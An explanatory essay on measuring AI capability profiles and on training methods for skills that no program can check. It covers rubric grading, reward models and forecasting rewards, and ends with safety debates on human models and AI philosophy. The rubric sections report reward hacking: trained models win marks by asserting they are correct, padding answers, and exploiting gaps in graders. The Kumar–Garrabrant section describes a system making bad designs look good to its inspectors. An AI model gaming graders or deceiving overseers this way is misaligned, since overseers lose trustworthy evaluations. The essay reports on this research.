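*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) bases a broader capability profile on human intelligence testing. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can match or exceed the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The profile covers ten abilities, worth 10 points each, taken from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists built by studying which test scores tend to rise and fall together in people.

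| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

GPT-5's scores largely fit the old belief, with full marks in mathematics and weak vision, but GPT-4's don't. GPT-4's mathematics score was half its general knowledge score and also lower than its reading and writing score. It got full marks for arithmetic but none for geometry or calculus. Within on-the-spot reasoning, it also scored 0 out of 2 for deduction, which means drawing conclusions that must follow from the premises.

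Mathematics and deduction are the most formal parts of the framework and are together worth 12 points. GPT-4 scored 4 of them and GPT-5 scored all 12. Someone judging from the 2023 scores alone would have concluded that AI systems are by nature knowledgeable and good at writing but unable to reason. In 2025, models still ran on the same kind of chip, but developers had started training them on problems whose answers a machine can check.

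The scale probably understates how far AI systems' mathematical ability has since pulled ahead of their other abilities. The maximum of ten points represents the skill of a highly proficient educated adult, so a model would get no extra credit for more advanced work, such as helping to prove the Riemann hypothesis. The framework also leaves out physical skill, where AI systems are weakest.

Several low scores need interpretation. GPT-4 scored zero for vision and hearing because the system tested could not process images or sound, which was partly a design choice. Both models read, write and do simple sums very quickly, but they scored only 3 for speed because most of the speed tests involve tasks such as reacting to a signal or moving a pointer. Both scored zero for long-term memory storage because neither could reliably retain what it had learned from one session to the next. Developers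 often get around this by giving the model a very long input that contains everything it might need. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and warn that they can make a system look more general than it is.

*A Definition of AGI* acknowledges that weighting abilities equally is a choice. A model with 90 points and no long-term memory would look nearly complete but would be impaired by something like amnesia, so the paper recommends reporting the whole profile as well as the total. In August 2026, the paper's website still showed results for only two models. Later models would presumably score higher for vision, given their gains on visual puzzles.

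### One ability or many

Separate scores for ten abilities are less useful because the abilities largely rise together. Epoch AI compared how different tests rank the same models and found a median correlation of 0.73. The correlation was only slightly higher for tests in the same category, such as two mathematics tests (0.79), than for tests in different categories (0.68).

Some of this agreement arises because newer models are better than older ones at nearly everything. If the models span several years, scores on almost any two tests will correlate, just as children with bigger feet know more words because both feet and vocabularies grow with age.

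Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* uses principal component analysis to look for the pattern behind the correlations. This method finds the weighted sum of test scores that captures the most variance, a measure of how much the models differ. It then finds a second weighted sum, uncorrelated with the first, that captures the most remaining variance, and so on.

The first component captured about half the variance. It looks like general capability, because the tests that counted most towards it all had positive weights, from 0.30 for the science questions of GPQA Diamond to 0.19 for the hardest tier of FrontierMath. However, most models had not taken every test, and Epoch AI filled the gaps using the scores of similar models, which may make scores on different tests look more correlated than they are.

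The second component was much smaller than the first, and only just larger than random data would produce. Models scored high on it if they were good at operating a computer or doing simulated office work, and low if they were good at answering questions about videos, predicting where a ball will land, or solving FrontierMath's hardest problems. The five highest models on this component were all Claude models, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI.

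The hardest mathematics was on the same side of the main division among models as tasks involving videos and falling balls. If that division were between formal reasoning and perception, they should have been on opposite sides.

The large first component has two possible explanations. In what Epoch AI calls the "deep" world, a single underlying ability determines how well models do on seemingly unrelated tasks, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and developers have to work on each one. The scores still rise together because customers want models that can do many things, and developers invest in all the abilities at once.

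Benchmark scores would look about the same whether the contingent view or the deep view were true, and the history of AI offers examples of each. AlphaGo was superhuman at Go and could do nothing else, as the contingent view would suggest. Early language models learned only to predict text, yet they beat specialised programs at one language task after another, which fits the deep view. Anthropic's models are slight evidence for the contingent view, because the company had concentrated on coding agents and the models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a by-product.

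A later comparison slightly strengthens that evidence. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) compares each Claude model's overall score with its scores in the two subjects. The models did better at software than their overall scores implied, across most generations, and worse at mathematics. By May 2026 the gap in mathematics seemed to be closing, since Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were both within a point of their overall scores. Six months later, Claude helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis.

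One company's models led in programming but not in mathematics, though both fields are formal and often easy to check. If both skills came from one formal ability, the models should have led in both. Developers' priorities explain the gap better, but one company's models are a small sample.

These scores compare models only with other models. A Claude model could be below average for an AI system at mathematics and still be far better at it than nearly all people.

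The same limit applies to principal component analysis. The ADeLe Team, which has developed a rival method, points out that an ability shared by every model explains none of the differences between them, so this kind of analysis won't find it. Suppose that every model scored 100% on a logic test and 10% on a mental rotation test. Machines would be better at logic, but the analysis would miss this because scores on each test would be the same for every model. The method can show whether formal reasoning varies separately from other skills among models, but not whether machines as a class are unusually good at it.

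The ADeLe Team also argues that it is inconsistent to believe both that models have only one to three underlying abilities and that their profiles are jagged. The two beliefs are compatible, because the first is about how models differ from one another and the second is about how they differ from people. All models could improve along the same single dimension and still have a profile that no human has.

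### Putting people on the same scales

A statistical model from September 2026 includes people as test-takers. Most people do almost perfectly on abstract puzzles like ARC-AGI and little better than guessing on graduate-level science, whereas many AI models do the opposite. No single scale of ability can produce both patterns, so the statistical model uses four.

Each test-taker, whether an AI model or a group of people, has four abilities. Each test has a difficulty and four weights, which set how much each ability counts. An S-shaped curve converts the weighted sum of the abilities, minus the difficulty, into a predicted score between the level of guessing and 100%. The researchers fitted all these numbers to published results and named each ability after the tests that depended on it most.

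| Scale | Tests that mainly define it | Best AI models compared with people |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | ARC-AGI, ARC-AGI-2, VPCT (the ball-prediction test) | Above the average person, below most other groups |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | Chemistry and biology questions, GPQA, FrontierMath | Above every group, including committees of experts |
| Agentic capabilities | Fixing software, freelance projects | About level with skilled generalists |
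| Older question-answering | Reading and general science quizzes | Unclear, because nobody had given these tests to the newest models |

Machines are ahead in science and mathematics and behind on visual puzzles, but this supports the old belief less than it first appears to, because the second scale seems to measure mostly how much a test-taker knows. On one chemistry test, experts scored 43.3% and the best model 80.9%. On GPQA Diamond, skilled generalists scored 22%, which is worse than guessing among four options. Every model on this scale since 2023 scored above all the human groups, but GPT-4 was still bad at three-digit multiplication that year, so exact calculation doesn't explain the models' lead.

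The scales also split up formal work. FrontierMath is on the same scale as the chemistry questions, while software is on a different scale, with freelance projects.

The data behind the four scales is very thin. The researchers had only 6% of the possible scores, about six per test-taker, and many different sets of abilities could explain those scores equally well. Repeated runs of the analysis produced different scales until the researchers added two assumptions. They required experts to be at least as good as generalists at everything, and they assumed that a new model is probably better than the last one in its family. Both assumptions are reasonable, but the scales depend on them as well as on the data.

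Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently, with the best AI models below the average person in fluid intelligence rather than above. The model also forecast that AI would match experts on that scale in spring 2027. That already looks too late, because ARC-AGI scores rose so fast in the autumn.

### Rating the questions

Another approach is to work out what each question requires before looking at who can answer it. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) introduces 18 scales for rating a question's demands, each running from 0 to 5 or more. *Nature* published the work in April 2026.

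In a well-known puzzle used to test children, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, Anne moves it to a box, and the child has to say where Sally will look for it. On these scales, the puzzle might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for reasoning about quantities. A question about what the overlaps among five groups imply about the first and last groups might rate 4 for logic and 0 for understanding minds.

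The method has three steps:

1. GPT-4o rates every question on every scale, using written descriptions and examples of each level. On a sample of questions, its ratings agreed well with those of five people.
2. A model answers the questions, 16,108 of them from 20 benchmarks. For each scale, the researchers plot how often it succeeds at each level of demand, leaving out questions that demand more of something else.
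3. The model's ability on that scale is the level at which it succeeds half the time. For Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, the figure for knowledge of natural science was 4.3.

The profile can then explain a failure. If a model's abilities on four scales are 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a question requires 0, 4, 1 and 0, the model will probably fail because it is at level 2 on the second scale and the question requires level 4. Adding harder questions to a benchmark lowers a model's average score but should hardly change its measured abilities. Other models' results don't affect them either, which avoids the main problem with principal components.

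The scales are also useful for checking what a "reasoning" test measures. A Chinese civil service examination that AI researchers use as a test of logic also makes considerable demands on most of the other abilities. In the supplement to the *Nature* version, Zhou and colleagues describe a model that is nearly perfect on GSM8K, a mathematical reasoning test, but does badly on another made up of hard Olympiad problems. Microsoft, one of the organisations behind the project, says in *ADeLe* that the same model can score above 90% on easier reasoning tests and below 15% on harder ones. Whether a model appears able to reason can therefore depend on how difficult the test is.

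Zhou and colleagues tested the ratings by using them to predict which questions a model would get right. Given one question that GPT-4o had answered correctly and one that it had got wrong, their predictor gave the first a better chance about 88% of the time. The average over 15 models was 84%. It fell to 75% for benchmarks that the predictor had not seen, still much better than the 50% expected from chance.

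This method comes closest to isolating formal reasoning, because it has separate scales for logic, for quantities and for knowledge of subjects like mathematics and computer science. The 15 models included several that reason at length before answering, such as OpenAI's o1. These did better than ordinary models on logic and quantities. They also did better at picking out relevant information and at understanding other minds, although the evidence on minds comes from only about 300 questions. Knowledge depended mainly on model size.

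Training models to reason therefore seems to have improved other skills as well as formal reasoning, which is good evidence that it didn't just bring out a talent for logic. Thinking for longer may instead help with any question that takes several steps, including questions about who believes what.

A profile of this kind can't show that machines are better at logic than at social understanding. Level 4 for logic and level 4 for understanding minds are defined by different descriptions, and all 15 test-takers were AI models. Comparing the two abilities would require human results on the same questions. The questions were also all text, so the profile leaves out most of perception and all of physical skill.

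### Whether formal tasks belong together

If formal reasoning were a distinct strength, models that were unusually good at one formal task should tend to be unusually good at others. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) provides one check on this. Across 19 models and five tests, one general factor explained 90% of the variance in scores, compared with 40% to 60% in studies of people. It still explained 77% after he removed the tendency of newer models to score higher.

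He then subtracted the general factor to see which of the five tests were still correlated. MATH (contest problems), GSM8K (school word problems) and HumanEval (short programs) are formal tests, while GPQA Diamond needs a lot of scientific knowledge and MMLU tests knowledge across many subjects. MATH was correlated with GPQA Diamond (0.59) and GSM8K with HumanEval (0.53), whereas a separate formal ability should have linked all three formal tests. In a related analysis of four tests, the two mathematics tests were negatively correlated in both of the periods with enough models to check.

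Arithmetic probably explains much of the negative correlation that Krakauer interprets as specialised abilities hidden beneath the general one. The general factor is close to a plain average of the five scores. Subtracting it leaves each model with five remainders that add up to about zero, so a model that is above its own average on one test has to be below it on another. With five tests, this alone would make the average correlation about −1/4, close to Krakauer's figure of −0.24.

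The positive pairs are more informative, but they may reflect how hard the tests are more than which kind of ability they measure. GSM8K and HumanEval are the easier tests, and models mastered them early. MATH and GPQA Diamond were still hard when some models began to reason at length, so those models scored higher than other models on both.

He also reports that the general factor has weakened. It explained 92% of the variance on four tests among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among four models released after September 2024, when reasoning models arrived. The drop would fit the contingent view if developers were starting to specialise, but four models are far too few to establish this, and he treats the result as provisional.

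None of these methods isolates formal reasoning as a distinct strength of AI systems. Comparisons between models repeatedly split formal tasks into different groups, separating software from mathematics and school arithmetic from contest problems. Comparisons of models with people either use very few tasks or mix mathematics with knowledge of chemistry.

A better test would separate formal reasoning from practice. It could compare formal tasks that developers have had little reason to train on, such as tracking the values of variables through a long program, with informal tasks that have plenty of training examples, such as working out where a photograph was taken. The same people would do both kinds of task. If formal reasoning comes naturally to AI systems, they should outperform people by more on the formal tasks than on the informal ones. So far, AI systems have done badly on the hardest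 of those programs and very well at locating photographs. But people would also find the longest programs hard, so the comparison needs their scores too.

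## Building systems with other strengths

Developers partly choose a model's capability profile when they choose what to train it on. But a developer who wants a system with excellent judgement needs a different training signal from the one DeepSeek used for R1-Zero, because no program can check whether advice was wise or a story was moving.

### Copying experts

Developers can train a model to imitate experts without scoring its output. They collect examples of expert work, and training makes the model more likely to write what the expert wrote. The model then continues a piece of work roughly as the expert might have done.

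This works well when good examples are plentiful. AlphaGo learned to propose moves from 29.4 million positions, but few other kinds of judgement are recorded on that scale. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) wanted models to write better research plans, and for machine learning they drew on 6,872 published papers. When they trained a small model to copy a summary of each paper's approach, its plans got worse. A stronger AI model judged that the plans met 3.4% of the requirements for a good plan, down from 12.0% before training. The small model picked up the style of the summaries, including their first word, but started to ignore explicit instructions.

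Part of the problem was that the summaries, written by another AI model, were so vague that they met only 24.1% of the requirements themselves. But in *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a model trained to copy expert answers to health questions also did badly. It scored 20.4% on part of HealthBench, a test of health advice, while the best method in the study scored 35.9%.

Imitation also leaves a model poorly prepared to recover from its own mistakes. A good driver rarely drifts off the road, so records of good driving contain few examples of how to get back on it.

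### Learning what people prefer

Most people can say which of two stories they like better, even if they couldn't write either. A reward model makes use of this. People compare pairs of answers, and a neural network learns to give each answer a score that predicts their choices. The usual formula comes from the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952. If two answers have scores a and b, the probability that someone prefers the first is

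P = eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ).

Scores of 2 and 1 give the first answer a predicted chance of being chosen of e² / (e² + e¹) = 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or about 73%. Only the difference matters, so scores of 12 and 11 also give 73%. If people choose the first answer less often than that, training moves the scores closer together. Once the network predicts people's choices well, developers use its scores as rewards, so a language model can train on millions of its own answers without anyone reading them.

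Putting every answer on a single scale loses some information. A 73% preference might mean that everyone finds the first answer slightly better, or that about three-quarters of people love it and the rest hate it.

A more serious problem is over-optimisation, where training continues to raise the score after the answers have stopped improving. Suppose people compare answers of 100 to 300 words and usually prefer the longer one because it is more thorough. The reward model may learn that longer is better. The language model then writes 900-word answers, which score higher even though readers give up halfway. The reward model was accurate on the answers people compared, but training led the language model to write answers unlike those.

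*RubricArmor* (2026) cites the standard experiment on this, by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton in 2023. They used one "gold" reward model to stand in for people's real preferences and trained other reward models to predict it. Optimising against these imitations raised the gold score at first and then lowered it. For the simplest method, which generates many answers and keeps the one with the highest score, the gain in the gold score followed the curve

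gain = d(α − βd),

where d measures how far the chosen answers have moved from the model's usual ones, and α and β depend on the reward model. If α is 1 and β is 0.1, the gain peaks at 2.5 when d is 5, and by the time d reaches 10 it has gone.

Developers can stop training early or penalise the model for moving too far from where it started, but both precautions limit what the model can learn. In one experiment by Goel and colleagues, a model met 29.7% of the requirements without the penalty and 23.3% with it.

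### Marking schemes for AI graders

Teachers who mark essays often use a rubric, a list of things that a good answer should do. Gunjal and colleagues had an AI model write a rubric of 7 to 20 items for each question in their training set, usually with a good answer to work from. A second AI model then used the rubric to mark each attempt. For a question about a deep cut that won't stop bleeding, part of a rubric might look like this:

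| Criterion | Weight | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Essential: says to press firmly on the wound | 1.0 | Yes |
| Important: explains when to call an ambulance | 0.7 | No |
| Optional: uses short, calm sentences | 0.3 | Yes |
| Pitfall: avoids recommending a harmful remedy | 0.9 | Yes |

The reward is the weight of the criteria the answer meets divided by the weight of all the criteria, which here is 2.2/2.9, or 0.76. RLVR is the special case where the rubric has one item, "the answer is correct".

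Gunjal and colleagues got slightly better results by showing the grader the whole rubric and letting it choose a single mark. Compared with marking without a rubric, this improved scores by up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA Diamond's science questions. The smaller gain is more convincing because the science questions are multiple-choice and have known answers. GPT-4o-mini graded the health answers in both training and testing, so some of the 31% could come from learning GPT-4o-mini's grading biases.

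A later paper from Scale AI, *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026), measured how much of this happens. The team trained models with either GPT-4o-mini or a stronger grader, and had three leading AI models check the marks for criteria that a model had only just begun to meet, according to its grader. Early in training on medical questions, all three checkers rejected 39% of the new marks that GPT-4o-mini had awarded. By the end they rejected 65%. With the stronger grader, the figure stayed between 15% and 21%. The most common mistake was to give full credit when a criterion asked for two things and the response contained only one.

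A better grader didn't solve the whole problem. The three checkers favoured the trained model over the original on 85.8% of medical questions when they used the rubric, but favoured the original on 78.4% when they judged the answers without it. The trained model's answers were more complete but also longer, less relevant and less accurate. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded an answer for including something. Listing the facts an answer should contain is fairly easy, but nobody can list every way it might mislead.

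Dreyfus made much the same point about betting on horses, where no list of relevant facts is complete. A rubric contains the part of an expert's judgement that someone put into words, and training pushes the model to exploit whatever they left out. AI models made all these comparisons, which weakens the evidence, but they would need to share a strong bias against the trained model to produce a reversal this large.

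Models also learn cruder tricks. *OPD Before RL* (2026) describes responses that win marks by stating that they are correct. After 600 training steps, all eight responses to the same prompt got full marks on 41.2% of prompts, so the rubric could no longer be used to tell those responses apart. Among the fixes researchers have tried, *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out random criteria at each step so that the target keeps changing, and *RAR²* (2026) grades each response several times and drops criteria that the grader scores inconsistently.

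The most convincing improvement so far comes from creative writing. Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, changed both the marks and the rubric:

1. A small model writes eight stories from the same prompt.
2. A frozen copy of the original model compares every pair on one criterion, such as whether the plot is clear. A story that beats five of the other seven gets 5/7, or 0.71.
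3. After 100 steps of training, the researchers add another criterion. The newest one always counts for half of the reward, and the older ones share the other half.

They chose 100 steps because, when they trained on one criterion for longer, the stories got worse overall after about step 100, even though the stories kept improving on that criterion. Adding a new criterion at that point let the model keep improving for more than 1,000 steps.

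Three professional annotators each compared 500 pairs of stories and preferred the trained model's 70.5% of the time. This is a real but modest gain in a skill that no program can check, and the training needed no human examples or ratings. With GPT-5.2 as the judge, the trained 4-billion-parameter model still lost 72% of its contests against an untrained 14-billion-parameter model. One of three AI judges, Claude Opus 4.5, usually preferred the trained model's stories in direct comparisons but gave them slightly lower marks on a rubric.

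Training on research plans gave a similar result. Goel and colleagues extracted a goal and a rubric from each paper. The model wrote a plan from the goal alone, and a grader marked it using the rubric. Experts in machine learning preferred the trained model's plans to the original model's 70% of the time, and gave them an average mark of 7.89 out of 10, compared with 7.31 for the original's. But they usually found the original model's plans more feasible, and nobody carried out any of the plans. The researchers used the version from training step 100, because after about step 120 the grader's marks kept rising but a stronger model's marks did not.

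### Waiting for the outcome

Forecasts are hard to judge when someone makes them, but events eventually settle the matter. *Future-as-Label* (2026) treats such events as verifiers that answer late. What goes in is a question with a date, and the training produces a model that gives better probabilities. If the model gives a probability p, and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, the reward is

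r = 1 − (p − y)².

This is one minus the Brier score, and it rewards honest forecasts. If an event has a 70% chance, forecasting 70% earns 0.79 on average, while forecasting 100% earns 0.70. In general, when the true chance is q, the average reward changes with the forecast p at a rate of 2(q − p), so it is highest when p equals q.

Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026), in *Do Your Own Research*, avoided the wait by using 2,113 questions from the prediction market Polymarket whose answers were already known. The model could search the web before each forecast and might have found the answer there, so filters removed pages from after the forecast date, and another AI model checked the remaining results for hints. The question dates also had to fall after the model's release, because the answers might otherwise have been in its pretraining data.

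On 265 new questions, the trained model had an average Brier score of 0.254, against 0.256 for the much larger Claude Opus 4.5 (lower is better). Always answering 50% would have scored 0.25, better than every model tested, though Afifi and colleagues present their result as beating the leading models. The market's prices scored 0.189. Training made the model's stated confidence more realistic, and the questions were hard, since the researchers had excluded any that traders considered nearly settled. Still, the result is stronger evidence that this kind of training is possible than that it produces good judgement.

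Training on new questions avoids leaks but causes delays. *FutureWorld* (2026) collects questions every evening about the following day and looks up the answers a day later. Over five days, it discarded an average of 35.65% of the questions because it could not find answers by then.

Other outcomes, such as citations, take years to accumulate. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) describes training a reward model to predict which of two papers other scientists cited more, then training a second model to propose ideas that the reward model scores highly. Citations reflect fashion as well as merit, and the second model can over-optimise against this reward model, as it can against any other.

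Old records are also much less useful for decisions than for forecasts. A forecast on Polymarket rarely changes the event, so researchers can fairly score a different forecast against the same outcome. But if a nurse calls a doctor and the patient recovers, the records don't show what would have happened if she had waited. A model trained on those records can learn to predict which patients will get worse more easily than it can learn how to help them.

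### Practising in an imagined world

Robotics has the opposite problem. Anyone can see whether a robot put the cup in the sink, but each attempt takes time and may break the cup. In a simulator, attempts are faster and break nothing. Engineers supply the laws of physics and a description of the robot, then train a control policy on thousands of hours of simulated practice. They usually vary the friction, weights and motor strengths at random so that the policy doesn't depend on one set of values. The method breaks down where the physics is hard to describe, as with cloth.

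A learned world model replaces the hand-written physics with a neural network. Given a camera image and a motor command, it predicts the next image. The robot can use these predictions to test actions before it moves. In 2022, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, used this method to teach a four-legged robot to walk in about an hour, with no simulator. Meta's V-JEPA 2, from 2025, learned from more than a million hours of video and then needed less than 62 hours of robot recordings to plan simple pick-and-place movements in new laboratories. Ordinary video can therefore fill part of the robot data gap.

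But small prediction errors build up over a long plan. A policy trained inside the model can also depend on the model's errors, which is another case of over-optimisation. If the network wrongly predicts that a full glass stays upright when the arm jerks, the policy will learn to jerk the arm.

### What a score costs

| Source of the score | Cost and speed | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | Usually seconds or less; longer for enormous proofs | Almost never wrong |
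| Expert comparing two research plans | 45 minutes of the expert's time | Experts often disagree |
| AI model with a rubric | One run of the grader | Agreed with stronger AI judges on 62% to 93% of criteria |
| Real event | Free for old questions; days or years for new ones | The outcome is certain, but one outcome reveals little about a probability |
| Simulator | A fraction of a second | Exact inside the simulation, sometimes wrong about the world |

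Experts are too slow to score most of the training. R1-Zero made about 5.3 million attempts. If experts compared that many research plans in pairs, at 45 minutes a pair, the work would take about two million hours, or 1,000 people working for a year. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls continuous human feedback infeasible for this reason. The paper instead uses an AI judge, checked by hand on a small sample. The judge's scores differed from the human scores by 0.095 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1.

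Graders don't need to be right every time. Cohen's kappa measures agreement on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Goel and colleagues' panel of AI judges had a kappa of 0.297 with the experts. With two equally common answers, that would mean agreeing about 65% of the time. Motwani and colleagues cite a kappa of about 0.6 for experts judging creative writing, or 80% agreement on the same assumption. Random mistakes largely cancel out over thousands of comparisons, so a grader that is right 65% of the time can still help train a model, but a consistent bias toward long answers doesn't cancel out.

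Training on judgement may carry over to other subjects more than training on mathematics does. Goel and colleagues' model for medical research improved by 15% on machine-learning research plans and by 17.5% on plans from a mixture of sciences, where it improved more than the model trained on those sciences. AI models graded the plans, so part of the improvement may come from learning a style that AI graders score highly in any subject. The results still fit Hu and colleagues' finding that training in less structured subjects can carry over to others.

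Developers can therefore train abilities that no program can check. However, the gains so far are smaller and less certain than those from RLVR, and people have to keep checking that the gains are real.

### Keeping a system ignorant of people

Some safety researchers would leave one of these abilities out. In *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), Ramana Kumar of DeepMind and Scott Garrabrant of the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that developers should look for ways to build powerful AI that doesn't learn to predict what people think and want.

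Their main argument is that people can check an AI system's work more reliably when the system knows little about them. Suppose a system designs a transport network for a new city. If it knows a lot about transport and nothing about planners, the planners' approval is good evidence that the design is good. If it also knows what planners approve of, it may have found a design that merely looks good. Imagine 100 possible designs, of which 10 are good and look good. If 5 of the 90 bad ones also look good by accident, a design that passes inspection has a 67% chance of being good. If knowledge of the inspectors lets the system make 45 of the bad ones look good, the chance falls to 18%. Kumar and Garrabrant compare such a system to a student who studies past exam papers instead of the subject.

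They also worry about mistakes in building the system. A programming error that reverses a goal does less harm if the goal is solving puzzles than if it is human happiness. And a system that understands people well needs very little change before it can manipulate them.

In 2020, Evan Hubinger, another AI safety researcher, described a more specific plan, which he called STEM AI. Developers would train a system only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and inspect its internal workings to check that it wasn't reasoning about anything else. The system would fit the popular image of computers as excellent at proofs but bad with people. Hubinger thought it could bring enormous economic benefits, for instance through new materials or medicines. But he also saw that it couldn't help make later AI systems safe, since that requires thinking about people. It might even make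 the world more dangerous by speeding up technology alone.

The practical objection is that the strongest systems for science and mathematics are language models, which learn about people from pretraining on human writing, whether or not anyone wants them to. They beat the average person on written tests of emotional intelligence. R1-Zero practised mainly on checkable problems and wrote poorly, but its pretraining text still covered love, fraud and office politics. Kumar and Garrabrant had already written in 2019 that a system trained on human text and video was much more likely to learn about people than one trained in a computer-generated world.

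Some scientific systems are trained without human writing. AlphaGeometry's language model learned from program-generated proofs, so it presumably learned nothing about people, but it can only do geometry. A developer could try removing novels, news and conversations from a model's training text, but scientific papers are also written for people, and even a puzzle reveals something about the person who wrote it. Nobody has shown that a system can learn enough from such filtered text to compete with ordinary models, so a company that tried this would probably fall behind.

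Kumar and Garrabrant also admit that a system without human models is hard to put to good use. Someone has to turn a goal like "design a good transport network" into a precise task that doesn't mention what passengers like. They call for more research and don't claim their arguments are decisive.

### Putting judgement first

Other writers fear the profile that STEM AI would produce. In *The argument from philosophical difficulty*, Wei Dai (2019), a computer engineer known for his work on cryptography and decision theory, argues that deciding how to direct humanity's future requires making AI safe and also solving many philosophical problems, such as whether people should create digital minds and whether those minds could suffer. Dai considers several ways this might go, including that people could learn far more philosophy before they develop further technology, or could work out how philosophical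 reasoning works and build that into an AI system. He thinks none of the options is easy.

In a later interview with Forethought, a research organisation, Dai discussed whether AI systems' wisdom must lag dangerously behind their coding, mathematics and science. The methods above give some reason to expect a lag, since proofs are much easier to score than wisdom. Companies also earn more from code than from philosophy. On this view, developers should work hardest on the abilities neglected in training, so that people can get good advice about new technologies before those technologies arrive.

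In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that AI systems will themselves meet philosophical questions that people can't answer for them. Developers can use familiar cases to train a system not to manipulate anyone, but those cases may not settle whether an AI tutor is manipulating a student if it chooses whichever true explanation will keep the student studying longest. Carlsmith wants the system to extend the idea of manipulation to new cases as people would on reflection, even if there is no single correct answer.

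The pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog is more hopeful that this ability will arrive without special effort. *Can AI do philosophy?* points out that human philosophical ability was a by-product of general intelligence, which evolved for other purposes. Training AI systems on checkable tasks might give them philosophical ability too. Bentham's Bulldog thinks this could go either way, and sees about a 60% chance that people could in principle build AI systems that answer the important moral questions correctly.

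The essay also offers two plans in case the ability doesn't develop on its own. In one, philosophers grade AI systems on the quality of their reasoning, the best systems grade the next generation, and so on. This relies on good philosophy being easier to recognise than to produce. The same assumption worked up to a point for short stories, but in the rubric experiments, capable judges with an incomplete idea of quality favoured the worse model. Under this plan, each generation would pass its blind spots to the next.

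The other plan, from the researcher Carl Shulman, is to build several superintelligent systems that reason in different ways, for instance by giving more or less weight to intuition. Developers would test them on questions with checkable answers in mathematics, science and forecasting, then ask the best performer about philosophy. Bentham's Bulldog concedes that the best way to reason about physics may not be the best way to reason about ethics, where the right answer may depend on starting from the right intuitions.

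Neither plan fully answers Dai, whose concern is partly about timing. Shulman's plan needs systems that are superhuman at science, so progress in philosophy would come after the new technology. This delay matters a great deal if the technology forces people to make irreversible decisions early, but less if they can wait until they understand more. Work on the ladder could start now, since its first step needs only philosophers willing to mark many essays.
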